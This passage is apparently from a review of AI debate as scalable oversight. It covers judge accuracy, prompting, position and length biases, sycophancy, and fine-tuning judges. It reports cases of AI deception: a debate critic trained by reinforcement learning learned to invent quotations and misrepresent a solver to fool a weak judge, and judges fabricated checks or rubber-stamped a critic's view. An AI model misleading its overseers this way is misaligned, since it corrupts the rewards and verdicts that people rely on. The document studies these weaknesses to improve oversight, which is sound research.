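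As this table shows, a judge may make up what looks like a check. Stronger judges did this too. Qwen3.5-35B once rejected a correct program that both debaters had approved, claiming that it would overwrite the last item in a list, though the line just above the one it cited prevents that. The reviewer found such elaborate false arguments in most verdicts that rejected a right answer. When judges endorsed wrong answers, they had usually checked too little. On the logic puzzles, they nearly always accepted the proposer's rule and checked the answer only against that rule.

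### Verification or agreement with a better critic

The evidence for the second condition is weaker than for the first. One model labelled all the verdicts, and no person checked a sample. The rates also have margins of error of 10 to 13 points, although these are too small to explain gpt-oss-20B's drop from 82% to 31%.

Figures the team added to *When does debate help a weak judge?* in June 2026 point to a more serious problem. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The team concluded that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's skill, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's view. Questions that fool the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain some of the difference. But the reviewer credited this same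 judge with verification in 98% of its correct debate verdicts, so a judge can apparently write out a check and still end up with the critic's answer, right or wrong.

A judge who simply copied a better critic would also improve. In the original five pairings, the critic's lead and the judge's checking were either both present or both missing, so the experiment cannot show whether checking adds anything. A pairing with a strong critic and a trusting judge would help separate their effects. So would planting false objections in the transcripts to see whether the judge rejects them.

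The distinction matters more if the critic has an incentive to mislead. The researcher who questioned macro-F1 also objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like a helper for the judge than a debate opponent. The team accepted that its format was not adversarial.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to judge mathematics solutions from a stronger model in training. The critic's reward rose with how often the judge rejected the solution. Without a critic, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 during training, and it began to accept unjustified steps. With a critic, it continued to work through the solutions step by step. But when the judge was weakened by removing its chain of thought, the critic learned to invent quotations and falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it.

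### One critique and an audit

The speeches after the critic's opening did not measurably change macro-F1 in the three pairings that gained. Judges reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. In the smallest Qwen pairing, the later speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to endorsement and 28 the other way, without improving macro-F1.

Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a cheaper procedure in which one model answers, another gives a single critique, and the judge decides. In the Gemini pairing, this cost about $0.13 per puzzle, compared with $0.49 for a full debate. They tested only models that were not learning from the verdicts, so later speeches might still be useful in training.

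Elasky and colleagues also propose an audit before anyone uses debate to label answers. The first step is to measure, on a small set of problems with known answers, whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does alone. The second is to run some short debates and read the verdicts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims. If either check fails, they expect that more rounds will not help.

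The audit needs problems with known answers, and these are scarce in the areas where the researchers most want to use debate, such as research proposals and experimental plans. They say they do not know whether their findings apply there. They also offer the critic's lead as an explanation that fits five pairings, not as an established law. In all five, the judge and critic came from the same model family and may share blind spots.

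The June update added mathematics problems, bringing the number of pairings to eight, of which five gained. The gpt-oss pairing gained on mathematics after showing no gain on code, so an audit result on one kind of task may not hold for another. Even the mathematics gain is doubtful. The gpt-oss judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.682 after consultancy to 0.746 after debate, but it was 0.750 when the judge saw the answer alone, so debate only made up for the harm done by the consultant's speeches.

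Mathematics is also an awkward test of criticism. The team had left it out of the May paper because models sometimes reached the right final answer through faulty reasoning. In such cases, a critic that correctly identifies the faulty step may persuade the judge to reject a correct answer.

### Judges and debaters with tools

Running the program on the input 0 would have settled the gpt-oss dispute, but the judges in these debates had only text. Critics sometimes showed them false traces of correct programs. Critics objected to a correct answer in 3.0% to 10.7% of code debates but at most 1.7% of logic debates. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to how plausible a false trace looks to a reader who isn't running the code.

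To widen the gap in ability between debaters and judge, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, gave a calculator to some of the debaters (versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku) but no tool to the judge. GPT-4o-mini judged debates on 100 school mathematics problems.

They measured how much better an expert scores with the judge when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. Out of a maximum of 2, debate scored about 1.4, the judge alone 1.2 and consultancy 0.3 to 0.4. These averages combine debaters with and without calculators, so they do not show what the calculator contributed. The calculator may have helped little, because the team deliberately built the wrong answers around conceptual mistakes rather than arithmetic slips. They left tests of code execution and web search to future work.

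Researchers have studied tools for judges more outside debate. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave model judges web search and code execution to help them choose the better of two responses. The system first checks whether a tool would help. If so, it runs the tool on each response and passes the results to a model, which makes the final choice.

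The test of long factual answers used pairs in which one response contained planted errors. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. But with a more detailed prompt, which also asked it to write its own answer first, it reached 78% without tools and only 80% with them. Across all their tasks, Findeis and colleagues found that tools helped in many cases but not all.

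Judges can also learn when to use a tool. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained judges to write and run code while they evaluate an answer. They outperformed judges that reason only in text by up to 6.4% when scoring single answers and up to 7.7% when comparing two.

Neither of these experiments included a debate, but the two approaches could complement each other, because a judge who can run a program still has to decide which inputs to try. In the tree problem, the critic pointed the judge to where it should look. The judge working alone tried only the samples and a trivial case, and running the code on those would not have revealed any error.

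## Prompting language model judges and correcting their biases

The wording of a judge's prompt can change an experiment's results. In the larger Qwen pairing, for example, a simpler prompt nearly halved debate's lead. Biases such as a preference for the first answer or the longer speech persist even under careful prompts, so experimenters have to correct for them in how they collect speeches and count verdicts.

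### What the prompt contains

Khan and colleagues put everything the judge will know about a debate into one message. It describes the model as an expert judge of a debate about a short story it hasn't read. It then gives the rules for verified and unverified quotes, the question, two answers labelled A and B, a line matching each debater to an answer, and the transcript. It ends with instructions to consider the strengths and weaknesses of each side's arguments, and then to reason about which answer is more likely. The judge writes this reasoning between tags and gives its verdict on a new line as "Answer: A" or "Answer: B".

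The prompt for consultancy is nearly the same, except that it warns the judge that the consultant may be arguing for either the correct or the incorrect answer. The baseline prompts differ more. The naive judge, which sees no arguments, is told that it is a super-intelligent AI, that it must always choose an answer and that it should think step by step. The informed judge, which has the whole story, is also told that it is a super-intelligent AI, but it must output only its answer. Performance gap recovered combines the scores of all three judges, so it reflects slight differences in instructions as well as differences in information.

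Kenton and colleagues adapted these prompts for nine datasets. They replaced the word "quote" with "passage", because models asked for quotes often copied lines of dialogue when they needed evidence from the narration. They also ended every judge prompt with a reminder that the order of the answers is random and should not influence the verdict. Unlike Khan and colleagues, they had the judge state its answer without any reasoning, except in a separate test.

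### Reading the verdict

The simplest way to get a verdict is to have software read the letter or number on the judge's last line, which works as long as the judge follows the format. Kenton and colleagues rarely got an invalid answer, but their weakest judge, Gemma 7B, failed to answer debates on three datasets when they added six examples to its prompt. They suspect the longer text caused the failures.

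Experimenters can also look at the probabilities behind the answer. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it has to reply with A or B immediately, the probabilities of those two tokens show how strongly it leans. Model providers usually report them as logarithms, written here as ℓ, and the judge's confidence in A is

$$p_A = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A} + e^{\ell_B}}$$

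If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.72 and "B" 0.08, with the rest spread over other tokens, its confidence in A is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 90%.

Khan and colleagues used these probabilities to measure the judge's confidence and to choose between drafts in best-of-N sampling. To rate a draft, the scoring model read it next to a dummy reply in which the opponent only asserted that its own answer was best. In one published example, two drafts for the same answer received probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%, so the first was used in the debate. Kenton and colleagues had no access to such probabilities for their debater model. They also thought comparing the drafts directly was more principled, so they had a model pick the most persuasive of four.

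A verdict read from the first token comes without written reasoning, so both the verdict and its probability may differ from those the same model would give after reasoning through the case. GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities were also overconfident. Khan and colleagues expected better probabilities from GPT-4-Base, which lacks the later training that turns a model into an assistant, but it preferred the first position so strongly that it always chose A.

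### Reasoning before the verdict

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, with and without a written chain of thought before the decision. Chain of thought brought no consistent benefit and sometimes lowered accuracy. This is surprising, because a debate contains claims to compare and objections to follow up, and writing out the reasoning might be expected to help with both. The team suggests that a weak judge who reasons for itself may disregard better reasoning from the debaters.

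This explanation is plausible but untested, and it depends on the debaters' reasoning being worth following. Without debaters, chain of thought looks more useful. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a comparison of ways to reduce bias in model judges, found chain of thought to be the best single strategy for Claude, GPT-4o and Llama on LLMBar, a test of judges that includes adversarial examples. Reasoning also seems to matter when a debater has learned to mislead. In the reward-hacking experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a judge without chain of thought often believed a critic's invented quotations. Judging without chain of thought may be enough for debates between prompted models, but it is risky once training rewards debaters for fooling the judge.

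More reasoning doesn't help a judge that reasons poorly. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose wrongly. Twelve were about PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems built from statements such as "Fae is a cat". In eleven of these, the judge made a logical error, and the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw that the judge missed.

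The other twelve came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater used a reading that supported its answer. In two more, the judge overlooked part of the question. Instructing the judge to read the whole question might help in those two cases, but no judge prompt can resolve the ambiguity in the other six.

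### Worked examples

A prompt can also include finished debates with their correct verdicts, which is called few-shot prompting. Khan and colleagues took their examples from the human debates that Michael and colleagues collected in 2023. They used only debates with three rounds and fewer than 1,600 tokens, and removed the human judge's questions. Each example ended with the letter of the correct answer and no explanation, and the answer was A as often as B.

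Adding two to four example debates to the prompt raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about 6 percentage points, but GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse as the team added examples. For all the judges, accuracy levelled off or fell with larger numbers of examples, depending on which questions the team used. A weaker model may lose track of the case it has to decide when several other debates come before it, though the experiment did not test this.

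Khan and colleagues expected the most helpful examples in the prompt to be ones that human judges had got wrong, since easy cases would add little to what the model could already do. But up to four of these examples worked no better than randomly selected ones, and more than four made GPT-4-Turbo less accurate.

The team doesn't explain this result, but the errors in these debates suggest a possible reason. In nearly half of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. The transcript then makes the wrong side look stronger, while the example gives the other side's letter as the correct answer. A model might learn from such examples to distrust the better-supported answer. Because the examples include no explanation, the model also cannot see what the human judge should have noticed.

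Kenton and colleagues found no significant improvement from six examples, although they too balanced the position of the correct answer. They used different judges, and the 2024 results of Khan and colleagues suggest that six examples may already be more than is useful. The 6-point gain is therefore a result for GPT-4-Turbo on QuALITY, and another judge would need to be tested separately.

### A preference for one position

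Some judges favour an answer because of where it appears. Suppose a judge evaluates 100 debates. It picks the right answer in 60 and the wrong answer in 10, whatever order the answers are in. In the other 30, it cannot decide and picks whichever answer is labelled A.

| How the judge decides | Debates | Right if the correct answer is always A | Right if it is always B | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
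| By the arguments, correctly | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| By the arguments, wrongly | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| By the label A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| **Accuracy** | | **90%** | **60%** | **75%** |

The judge's ability is the same in every column. If the experimenter always puts the correct answer first, 15 points of the measured accuracy come from the order of the answers.

Khan and colleagues avoid this by having the model judge each debate twice, with the answers and speeches swapped the second time. Their debaters' prompts never mention A, B or the opponent's name, so the same speeches work in either position and the team only has to repeat the judging. In interactive debates, people address the debaters by name or letter, so the team has to run a new debate for each order.

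Swapping the answers revealed the strongest bias in GPT-3.5-Turbo, while GPT-4-Turbo's bias was about as small as that of human judges. The swap changes an answer's letter, its place in the list and its debater's turn to speak together, so it does not show which of these the judge responds to.

Khan and colleagues expected GPT-4-Turbo's confidence to be near 50% whenever a swap changed its verdict. Its average confidence was lower in those cases, but in 25% of cases it remained more than 98% confident even when it reversed its decision. High confidence therefore does not guarantee that a verdict would survive a change of order, and judging again with the order swapped catches errors that the first judgment's confidence does not reveal.

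Kenton and colleagues question whether the second judgment is worthwhile. Judging in both orders rather than one did not significantly change average accuracy and made the results only slightly less variable. Their finding differs from the earlier experiment's because they randomise the position of the correct answer in single-order runs. Khan and colleagues told them that the single-order runs in the earlier experiment always put the correct answer first, as in the 90% column above.

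Randomising the order gives the right accuracy on average but adds some noise. In the imaginary experiment, the correct answer would be in position A in about 15 of the 30 undecided debates, usually between 12 and 18, so measured accuracy would usually fall between 72% and 78%. Randomising is enough to estimate accuracy with hundreds of questions, because the noise is small, but judging both orders is safer with only a few dozen.

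Neither remedy makes the judge less biased. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, judges often preferred one position even when reminded that the order was random, and more so in debates than under the other protocols. Swapping only ensures that the preference helps the right and wrong answers equally. The judge still decides the 30 debates by their labels, so if its verdicts are used as training rewards, the rewards from those debates are noise.

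A system that has to give one verdict per case also needs a rule for when the two orders produce different verdicts. On LLMBar's adversarial examples, *Judging the Judges* found that position swapping lowered the accuracy of three models by 6.5 to 11.1 points, with the largest loss for GPT-4o. Averaging the accuracy scores from the two orders in an experiment cannot cause this kind of loss, because it discards no verdicts.

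### A preference for length

Khan and colleagues noticed this bias while trying to improve their debaters. In one method, a second model criticised each speech and the debater rewrote it. The rewritten speeches won more often, but they were also much longer, and the team could not tell whether the extra length or the other revisions had persuaded the judge.

To test how speech length affects model judges, Khan and colleagues held a tournament in which versions of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 aimed for speeches of 100, 200 or 300 words. GPT-4-Turbo judged their debates on 291 questions. The debaters' Elo ratings, which estimate skill from wins and losses, rose with speech length. From this and their other tests, the team concluded that model judges favour longer arguments even when they are of lower quality.

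They correct for this by making the speeches similar in length before the judge sees them. Each debater aims for 100 words, and the software rejects drafts under 70 or over 150 words. To get enough valid drafts, it samples three for each one it needs, or 48 per speech with best-of-16. If too few are valid, it shortens some of the rejected drafts and marks the cuts.

This procedure, called rejection sampling, is stricter than a limit in the prompt, which models often miss. Claude, for example, sometimes wrote 70 words more than the team asked for. But a 150-word speech is still more than twice as long as a 70-word one, so the longer speech could keep some advantage when the debaters are different models. This matters less when both are copies of GPT-4-Turbo, whose speeches stayed close to the target.

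Not every judge prefers longer responses. *Judging the Judges* tested this in 2026 with pairs in which one response was longer without being better. On a scale where zero means no preference, three of the models, including Llama, scored between +0.24 and +0.44 in favour of the longer response. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one at −0.12. When the longer response was more complete, all of the models usually chose it. A correction that assumes every judge favours length would be wrong for some models, so experimenters have to measure the bias of the judge they plan to use.

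### Believing what an expert asserts

Judges can also defer to whoever is speaking, which Khan and colleagues call sycophancy. In their experiments, judges believed unverified quotes, and a stricter prompt that gave them a visible mark to look for reduced this. A general instruction to be suspicious is less safe, since the smaller Qwen judge in the coding experiment did better after consultancy without that instruction.

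Deference does the most harm when only one expert speaks. In Kenton and colleagues' study of open consultancy, judges found the consultant equally convincing whether the answer it had chosen was right or wrong. When an opponent also argued, judges followed the expert's choice less often. They became much better at spotting a wrong choice and somewhat worse at accepting a right one.

In one published consultancy, the judge resisted the consultant's argument. The question was when an AI first beat a professional at the board game Go. The consultant had to defend a date before 2016 and claimed a victory in 1996. The judge asked for the names of the program and the player, and for a source. The consultant named a program, Handtalk, but never the opponent or a source, and retreated to a vaguer claim about the 1990s. The judge asked again, got no answer and chose 2016. Its own knowledge may have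 helped, since its first question already mentioned the famous victory of the program AlphaGo. It would have had less reason to doubt a claim about a story it had never read.

Newer judges still defer to debaters. On the 2026 logic puzzles, even Claude Opus 4.5, whose correct verdicts nearly always included its own checks, endorsed more wrong answers after it was shown the proposer's defence.

### Other biases and newer tests

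*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* lists another bias that matters for debate, a model's preference for its own writing. This bias cannot favour either side when both debaters are copies of the same model. When different models compete, the evidence is mixed. Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign that judges ranked models from their own family higher. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities suggested, and the team speculates that the judges preferred the style of their own model family.

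Rhetoric can also sway a judge in ways that word limits and swapped answers do not address. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models debate who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's speeches by adding length, jargon or logical fallacies, or by moving earlier information so that it would anchor the judge's opinion. Half of the rewrites helped the side accusing the real culprit, and the other half helped the side accusing an innocent suspect.

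Before recruiting people, the researchers showed every rewritten debate to six language models. They kept a rewrite only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. All 64 rewritten debates in the study therefore swayed at least one model. Because the researchers selected them for this effect, we can't use them to estimate how often such rhetoric works on models. The selection process does show that someone who can keep trying, as a debater can during training, will find a version that works.

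The 369 human participants shifted towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for each style ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Length had the largest estimate, but the longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so part of their effect may have been a sensible response to more evidence.

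A more important limitation is that Liu and colleagues left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the rebuttal answered the original argument and could not point out a fallacy added later. The experiment shows that style can influence a judge who reads both sides, but it removes debate's main protection, an opponent who can object. Repeating it with new rebuttals would show how much of the 8.6 points remains.

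### Judges with personas

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gave its GPT-4o judge the profile of an ordinary person, whereas most judge prompts describe an expert. The profiles matched the participants in the paper's human study, half of whom held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical ones. Each profile included age, gender, education, type of home area, politics, and beliefs about the origin of the virus, vaccines and masks. The judge decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o.

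| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |

The gain of 8.7 points is larger than the gain from worked examples, but it doesn't show that a more human judge is a better one. The people scored only 70.1%, so a judge that imitated them faithfully should not score 78.5%.

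The personas also did not bring GPT-4o's verdicts in debates closer to those of the human judges. It agreed with them on 67.9% of verdicts without a persona and 66.1% with one. Two judges with accuracies of 70.1% and 78.5% would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. In consultancy, however, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. Personas can evidently make the model's choices more like people's, but this does not explain the higher accuracy in debates.

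Tailoring arguments to the judge's persona explains little of the gain either. When the debaters did not know the persona, the judge still reached 77.3%, only 1.2 points less. The variety of personas also cannot explain the gain, because these figures are averages of single verdicts and a varied group's advantage over its members would come from voting.

The persona may instead have changed how GPT-4o used its own opinions. A judge that has to start from somebody else's beliefs might rely less on its first impression of a claim and more on the debate. Or the personas may hardly have mattered, because the default prompt was poor and many other additions would have improved it. The reported significance tests compare the persona judges with people (p < 0.01), so they do not show how reliable the gain over plain GPT-4o is. All the scores also come from a pool of only 121 claims on one subject.

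Two further prompts would help separate these explanations. A persona with an age, a home and a political outlook but no views on COVID-19 would show whether the beliefs matter. An instruction of the same length for the judge to set aside its first impression, with no description of a person, would show whether a persona is needed.

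## Fine-tuning language model judges on debates

Fine-tuning changes the judge model itself, whereas a prompt only gives it instructions. The experimenter supplies finished debates with the correct verdicts, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to bring its verdicts closer to the correct ones. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weak model, judged worse when they put human debates into its prompt as worked examples, but better when they fine-tuned it on debates from the same collection.

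### From transcripts to a trained judge

The experimenter first needs transcripts of debates on questions with known answers. Khan and colleagues took 569 samples from the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) combined sessions from that collection with sessions from Khan and colleagues' experiment, for a total of 851 debates and 760 consultancies. In the project described in Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, debaters based on Claude 2 instead wrote new speeches throughout the training run, on 1,586 questions from QuALITY.

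Each transcript becomes a training example with two parts. The input is the prompt a judge would normally see, with the question, the answers and the speeches. The target is the reply the model should learn to give. For each example, the training program calculates a loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt})$$

and adjusts the weights to make it smaller. If the model gives the target a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, it is only 0.11.

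The last step is to test the judge on questions that were not in the training data. Holding out whole stories is safer than holding out single questions, because QuALITY asks several questions about each story and a debate about one may reveal facts that help with another. Arnesen and colleagues dropped test questions whose story also appeared in the training transcripts, which left 433 questions. Anthropic picked its 500 test questions at random, so its judge had probably been trained on debates about some of the same stories.

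### Three targets for the same debate

Experimenters have trained judges on the gold label, on a human judge's verdict with its credence (the probability the human gave), and on the human's written reasoning. In the debate about "The Cool War", the human judge put 70% on B, the wrong answer, after the opening speeches, and 99% on A after the third round. For each kind of training, the table shows what a model would have to learn to write at each point. The reasoning is invented, but it is based on the judge's questions and notes.

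| Target | After the opening speeches | After the whole debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label | A | A |
| Human credence | Winner: Debater_B \| 70% | Winner: Debater_A \| 99% |
| Human reasoning | B quotes Pashkov at the sale. A has not shown that the fat little Russian is Pashkov. Answer: B | A has shown how Pashkov framed the Cubans, and B has not contested it. Answer: A |

Training on gold labels teaches the model to pick the correct side even when the speeches do not yet show which side that is. In this debate, the model is trained to answer A after the opening speeches, although a careful human reader preferred B at that point. From many such cases, the model might learn that a striking quotation is weaker evidence than it looks, but it might also learn to get the answer from something other than the debate.

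Gold labels can in principle teach a model how confident to be. Suppose the training data contains ten debates that look alike to the model, and answer A is right in seven of them. If the model gives A the same probability *p* each time, its total loss is

$$-7\log p - 3\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when *p* is 0.7. But real debates are rarely so alike, and a few hundred are not many. A model that memorises the answers can push its confidence towards 100% on every training example and remain overconfident on new ones.

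A human judge's credence conveys some of this uncertainty in each training example. In 2024, in an early version of Arnesen and colleagues' project, NYU's Alignment Research Group fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts and on gold labels, and found that human verdicts produced a better-calibrated judge. The group thinks this is because gold labels don't include confidences.

The disadvantage is that people make mistakes. Arnesen and colleagues estimate that about 10% of their labels are wrong. If these errors are random, the trained judge can avoid repeating them because most similar debates are labeled correctly. But if the same kind of argument repeatedly misleads people, the model will learn to misjudge it too.

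In both NYU reports, the probability that the trained judge assigned to each debater's name before writing it was better calibrated than the percentage it wrote down. The group suggests that learning to write uncertain percentages also made the model less certain about the name. Another possible reason is that human judges disagree with the gold label more often in close debates, so the names they chose reflect some uncertainty even without the percentages. Training a judge on human verdicts without the percentages would separate these explanations.

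Training the judge to imitate human reasoning worked worst. It made Khan and colleagues' judge less accurate, while training it to output only the letter of the correct answer made it more accurate. They believe that deliberation is hard for language models, and that imitating a person's reasoning keeps a model from learning to deliberate efficiently. The way training counts errors may also have contributed. When the target is a sixty-word explanation followed by one letter, the letter is a tiny part of the target, so most of the training teaches the model to sound like the human judge.

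Their result is about copying reasoning, but a judge can also learn through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for reaching the right verdict without giving it reasoning to copy. In a side experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* rewarded the stronger model for correctly classifying mathematics solutions as right or wrong. The model learned to do this reasonably well on problems outside its training set. The experiment was meant to check whether the critic had this ability, and the model had no debate to read, so it doesn't show how well such training would work for a judge of debates.

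### How much the training helped

| Experiment | Base model | Training data | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2023) | Claude 2, already fine-tuned | New model debates on 1,586 questions | Gold label | Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 569 samples from human debates | Gold label, or human reasoning | Gold labels brought it level with an untrained Claude 2.1; human reasoning lowered its accuracy |
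| NYU's Alignment Research Group (2024) | GPT-4-Turbo | Human and GPT-4-Turbo transcripts in equal numbers | Human verdict and credence | Accuracy rose from 69% to 74%; Brier score fell from 0.29 to 0.17 |
| Arnesen and colleagues (2024) | GPT-4-Turbo | 851 debates, 760 consultancies | Human verdict and credence | More accurate and better calibrated under both protocols |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A judge that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Before training, GPT-4-Turbo picked the right side 69% of the time but scored 0.29, worse than always answering 50%, because it assigned high probabilities to its wrong verdicts.

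Fine-tuning raised accuracy by about five points, which is no more than GPT-4-Turbo gained from a few worked examples in its prompt. The experiments used different debates, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that accuracy alone is a weak reason to fine-tune a strong model. The improvement in calibration is a better reason, especially when the judge's confidence will serve as a training reward.

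### Separating the judge's progress from the debaters'

In Anthropic's run, the judge and the debaters trained at the same time. For each question, one debater model wrote a speech for each answer without seeing the opposing speech. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the speech the judge preferred. On some of the questions, the judge also trained on the letter of the correct answer. Comparing only the first judge and debaters with the last judge and debaters would not have shown which of the two had caused an improvement.

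Anthropic instead saved versions of both models along the way and reported each judge's accuracy over the whole pool of debaters:

| Judge version | Accuracy with debates | Accuracy of a judge without debates |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| After 25 steps | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| After 50 steps | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Each judge faced the same mixture of weak and strong debaters, so the rise of 4.6 points came from the judge. Later versions of the debaters beat earlier ones, but when the team plotted judge accuracy against the skill of two equally matched debaters, it found no strong effect. Better debating therefore contributed little or nothing to accuracy in this run. The team suspects that the models of the time were not capable enough for such an effect to appear.

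The judge was less accurate when one debater was much stronger than the other, since a skilled debater arguing for the wrong answer can beat a weak one arguing for the right answer. After training, the final judge's accuracy fell notably less in these uneven debates than that of earlier versions, though it still had clear room for improvement.

The judge had not seen the test questions before, but the debaters came from the same family of models that produced its training speeches. It may therefore have learned those models' particular habits as well as general skills. A test with debaters from a different model would show how much of the gain carries over.

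Arnesen and colleagues instead kept their judge fixed and trained the debaters. Judge accuracy was about 4 points higher with the fully trained debaters than with the initial ones, so this gain came entirely from the debaters. The two projects used different models, so their results can't be used to tell whether training the judge or the debaters matters more.

### A calibrated judge as a source of rewards

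Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge before they trained any debaters. GPT-4-Turbo could already pick winners well without this training, but it had two faults that would have spoiled the debaters' training.

One problem was the model's sycophancy. It sided with the consultant in 72% of consultancies, even before the team trained the consultants to persuade. Since consultants are right only half the time, the judge must have been wrong in at least 22% of cases. Arnesen and colleagues wanted a judge that started from even odds, because a gullible one would make consultancy too easy for debate to beat. They trained a single judge on both debates and consultancies, so that any difference between the protocols could not come from using different judges. In the early version of the project, NYU's Alignment Research Group found that fine-tuning had removed the judge's preference for the consultant's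 side.

The other fault was overconfidence. GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities clustered near 0% and 100%, while the team needed finer differences to train the debaters. Its method has a debater write two versions of the same speech, plays each version through to the end of the debate, and records the judge's average confidence in that debater's answer, C₀ for one version and C₁ for the other. The debater then learns to prefer the first version with probability

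$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma (C_0 - C_1)}}$$

where γ controls how strongly a difference counts. The team set it to 7 for debates. If a calibrated judge gives 75% after one version and 60% after the other, P is 0.74, a moderate preference for the better speech. If an overconfident judge gives 99% after both, P is 0.5 and the debater learns nothing from the comparison. If the overconfident judge is undecided and swings from 99% to 1% over a trivial change, P is 0.999 and the debater learns a strong preference for no good reason.

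To test whether these finer differences matter, the team trained some debaters with rewards based on the judge's confidence and others with rewards based only on which version the judge preferred. Two variants of the confidence-based reward beat the preference-only method in 71% and 67% of debates. Using the judge's confidence directly, as in the formula, did slightly better than either variant. This shows that a debater can learn from degrees of confidence, but the team did not measure how much calibration contributes, which would require repeating the training with an uncalibrated judge.

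The judge was almost ideally calibrated, although some of its training labels did not quite match the text it had read. For the consultancies from Khan and colleagues' experiment, it saw only the first speech but was trained to predict the human verdict after the third. A person who has heard three speeches may be more confident than the first speech justifies. Arnesen and colleagues accepted this mismatch because later verdicts are more accurate.

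### Judges that answer without the debate

Fine-tuning can raise a judge's score without making it better at judging. The judge may pick up patterns in the wording of the questions and answers, or learn to rely on knowledge already in the base model. To detect this, experimenters train a second copy of the model on the same questions and gold labels but without the speeches. If this blind judge improves on new questions as much as the judge trained with them, the debates did not cause the improvement.

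Anthropic's blind judge stayed at about 67% on new questions throughout training, while the real judge's lead over it grew from 5.9 points to 10.7. The real judge must therefore have been getting more out of the speeches. However, it may have been remembering what happened in a story from one debate and using it to answer another question about the same story. The comparison with the blind judge can't rule this out, because the blind judge never sees any quotations to remember. Only a test on new stories would.

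The danger is greater when the questions are about general knowledge. George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller (2024), in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, used MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions on subjects such as chemistry, law and history. The judge may already know some of the answers. They reduced each question to two answers, fine-tuned the judges on 500 debates with gold labels, and tested them on 1,000 others:

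| Judge | Blind | Debaters: copies of the judge's model | Debaters: GPT-4o | Debaters: GPT-4o, best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 69.8% | 73.2% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 77.7% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 82.9% (not significant) | – | – |

The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 judge gained 4 to 6 points from debates between GPT-4o debaters and almost nothing from debates between copies of its own model. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 never did better than the trained blind judge, whichever debaters it judged.

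Training on debates did not always work. When George and colleagues mixed debaters of different skill, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, training did not improve the judge. They presume the judge learned to ignore the debates. This could happen if the weaker debaters' speeches were poor guides to the answer, because the judge would then reduce its loss more reliably by using its own knowledge.

If a judge scores the same as the blind judge, the debates did not improve its score. It may be ignoring them, or it may be reading them and misjudging them. An experimenter could test this by replacing the speeches in a test debate with speeches about an unrelated question, leaving the original question and answers unchanged. If the judge's verdicts hardly change, it is not using the debate. A judge that uses the debates should lose accuracy or at least become less certain.

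### Hints left in human transcripts

The transcripts that Michael and colleagues collected include the human judges' comments. By the last round, many judges had made up their minds, and Khan and colleagues noticed that they often wrote comments like "I'm leaning towards A". Because the human judges were usually right, a model fine-tuned on these transcripts can score well by copying the judge's stated leaning. A model that did this would not learn to weigh arguments, and it would have nothing to copy in a debate between two models.

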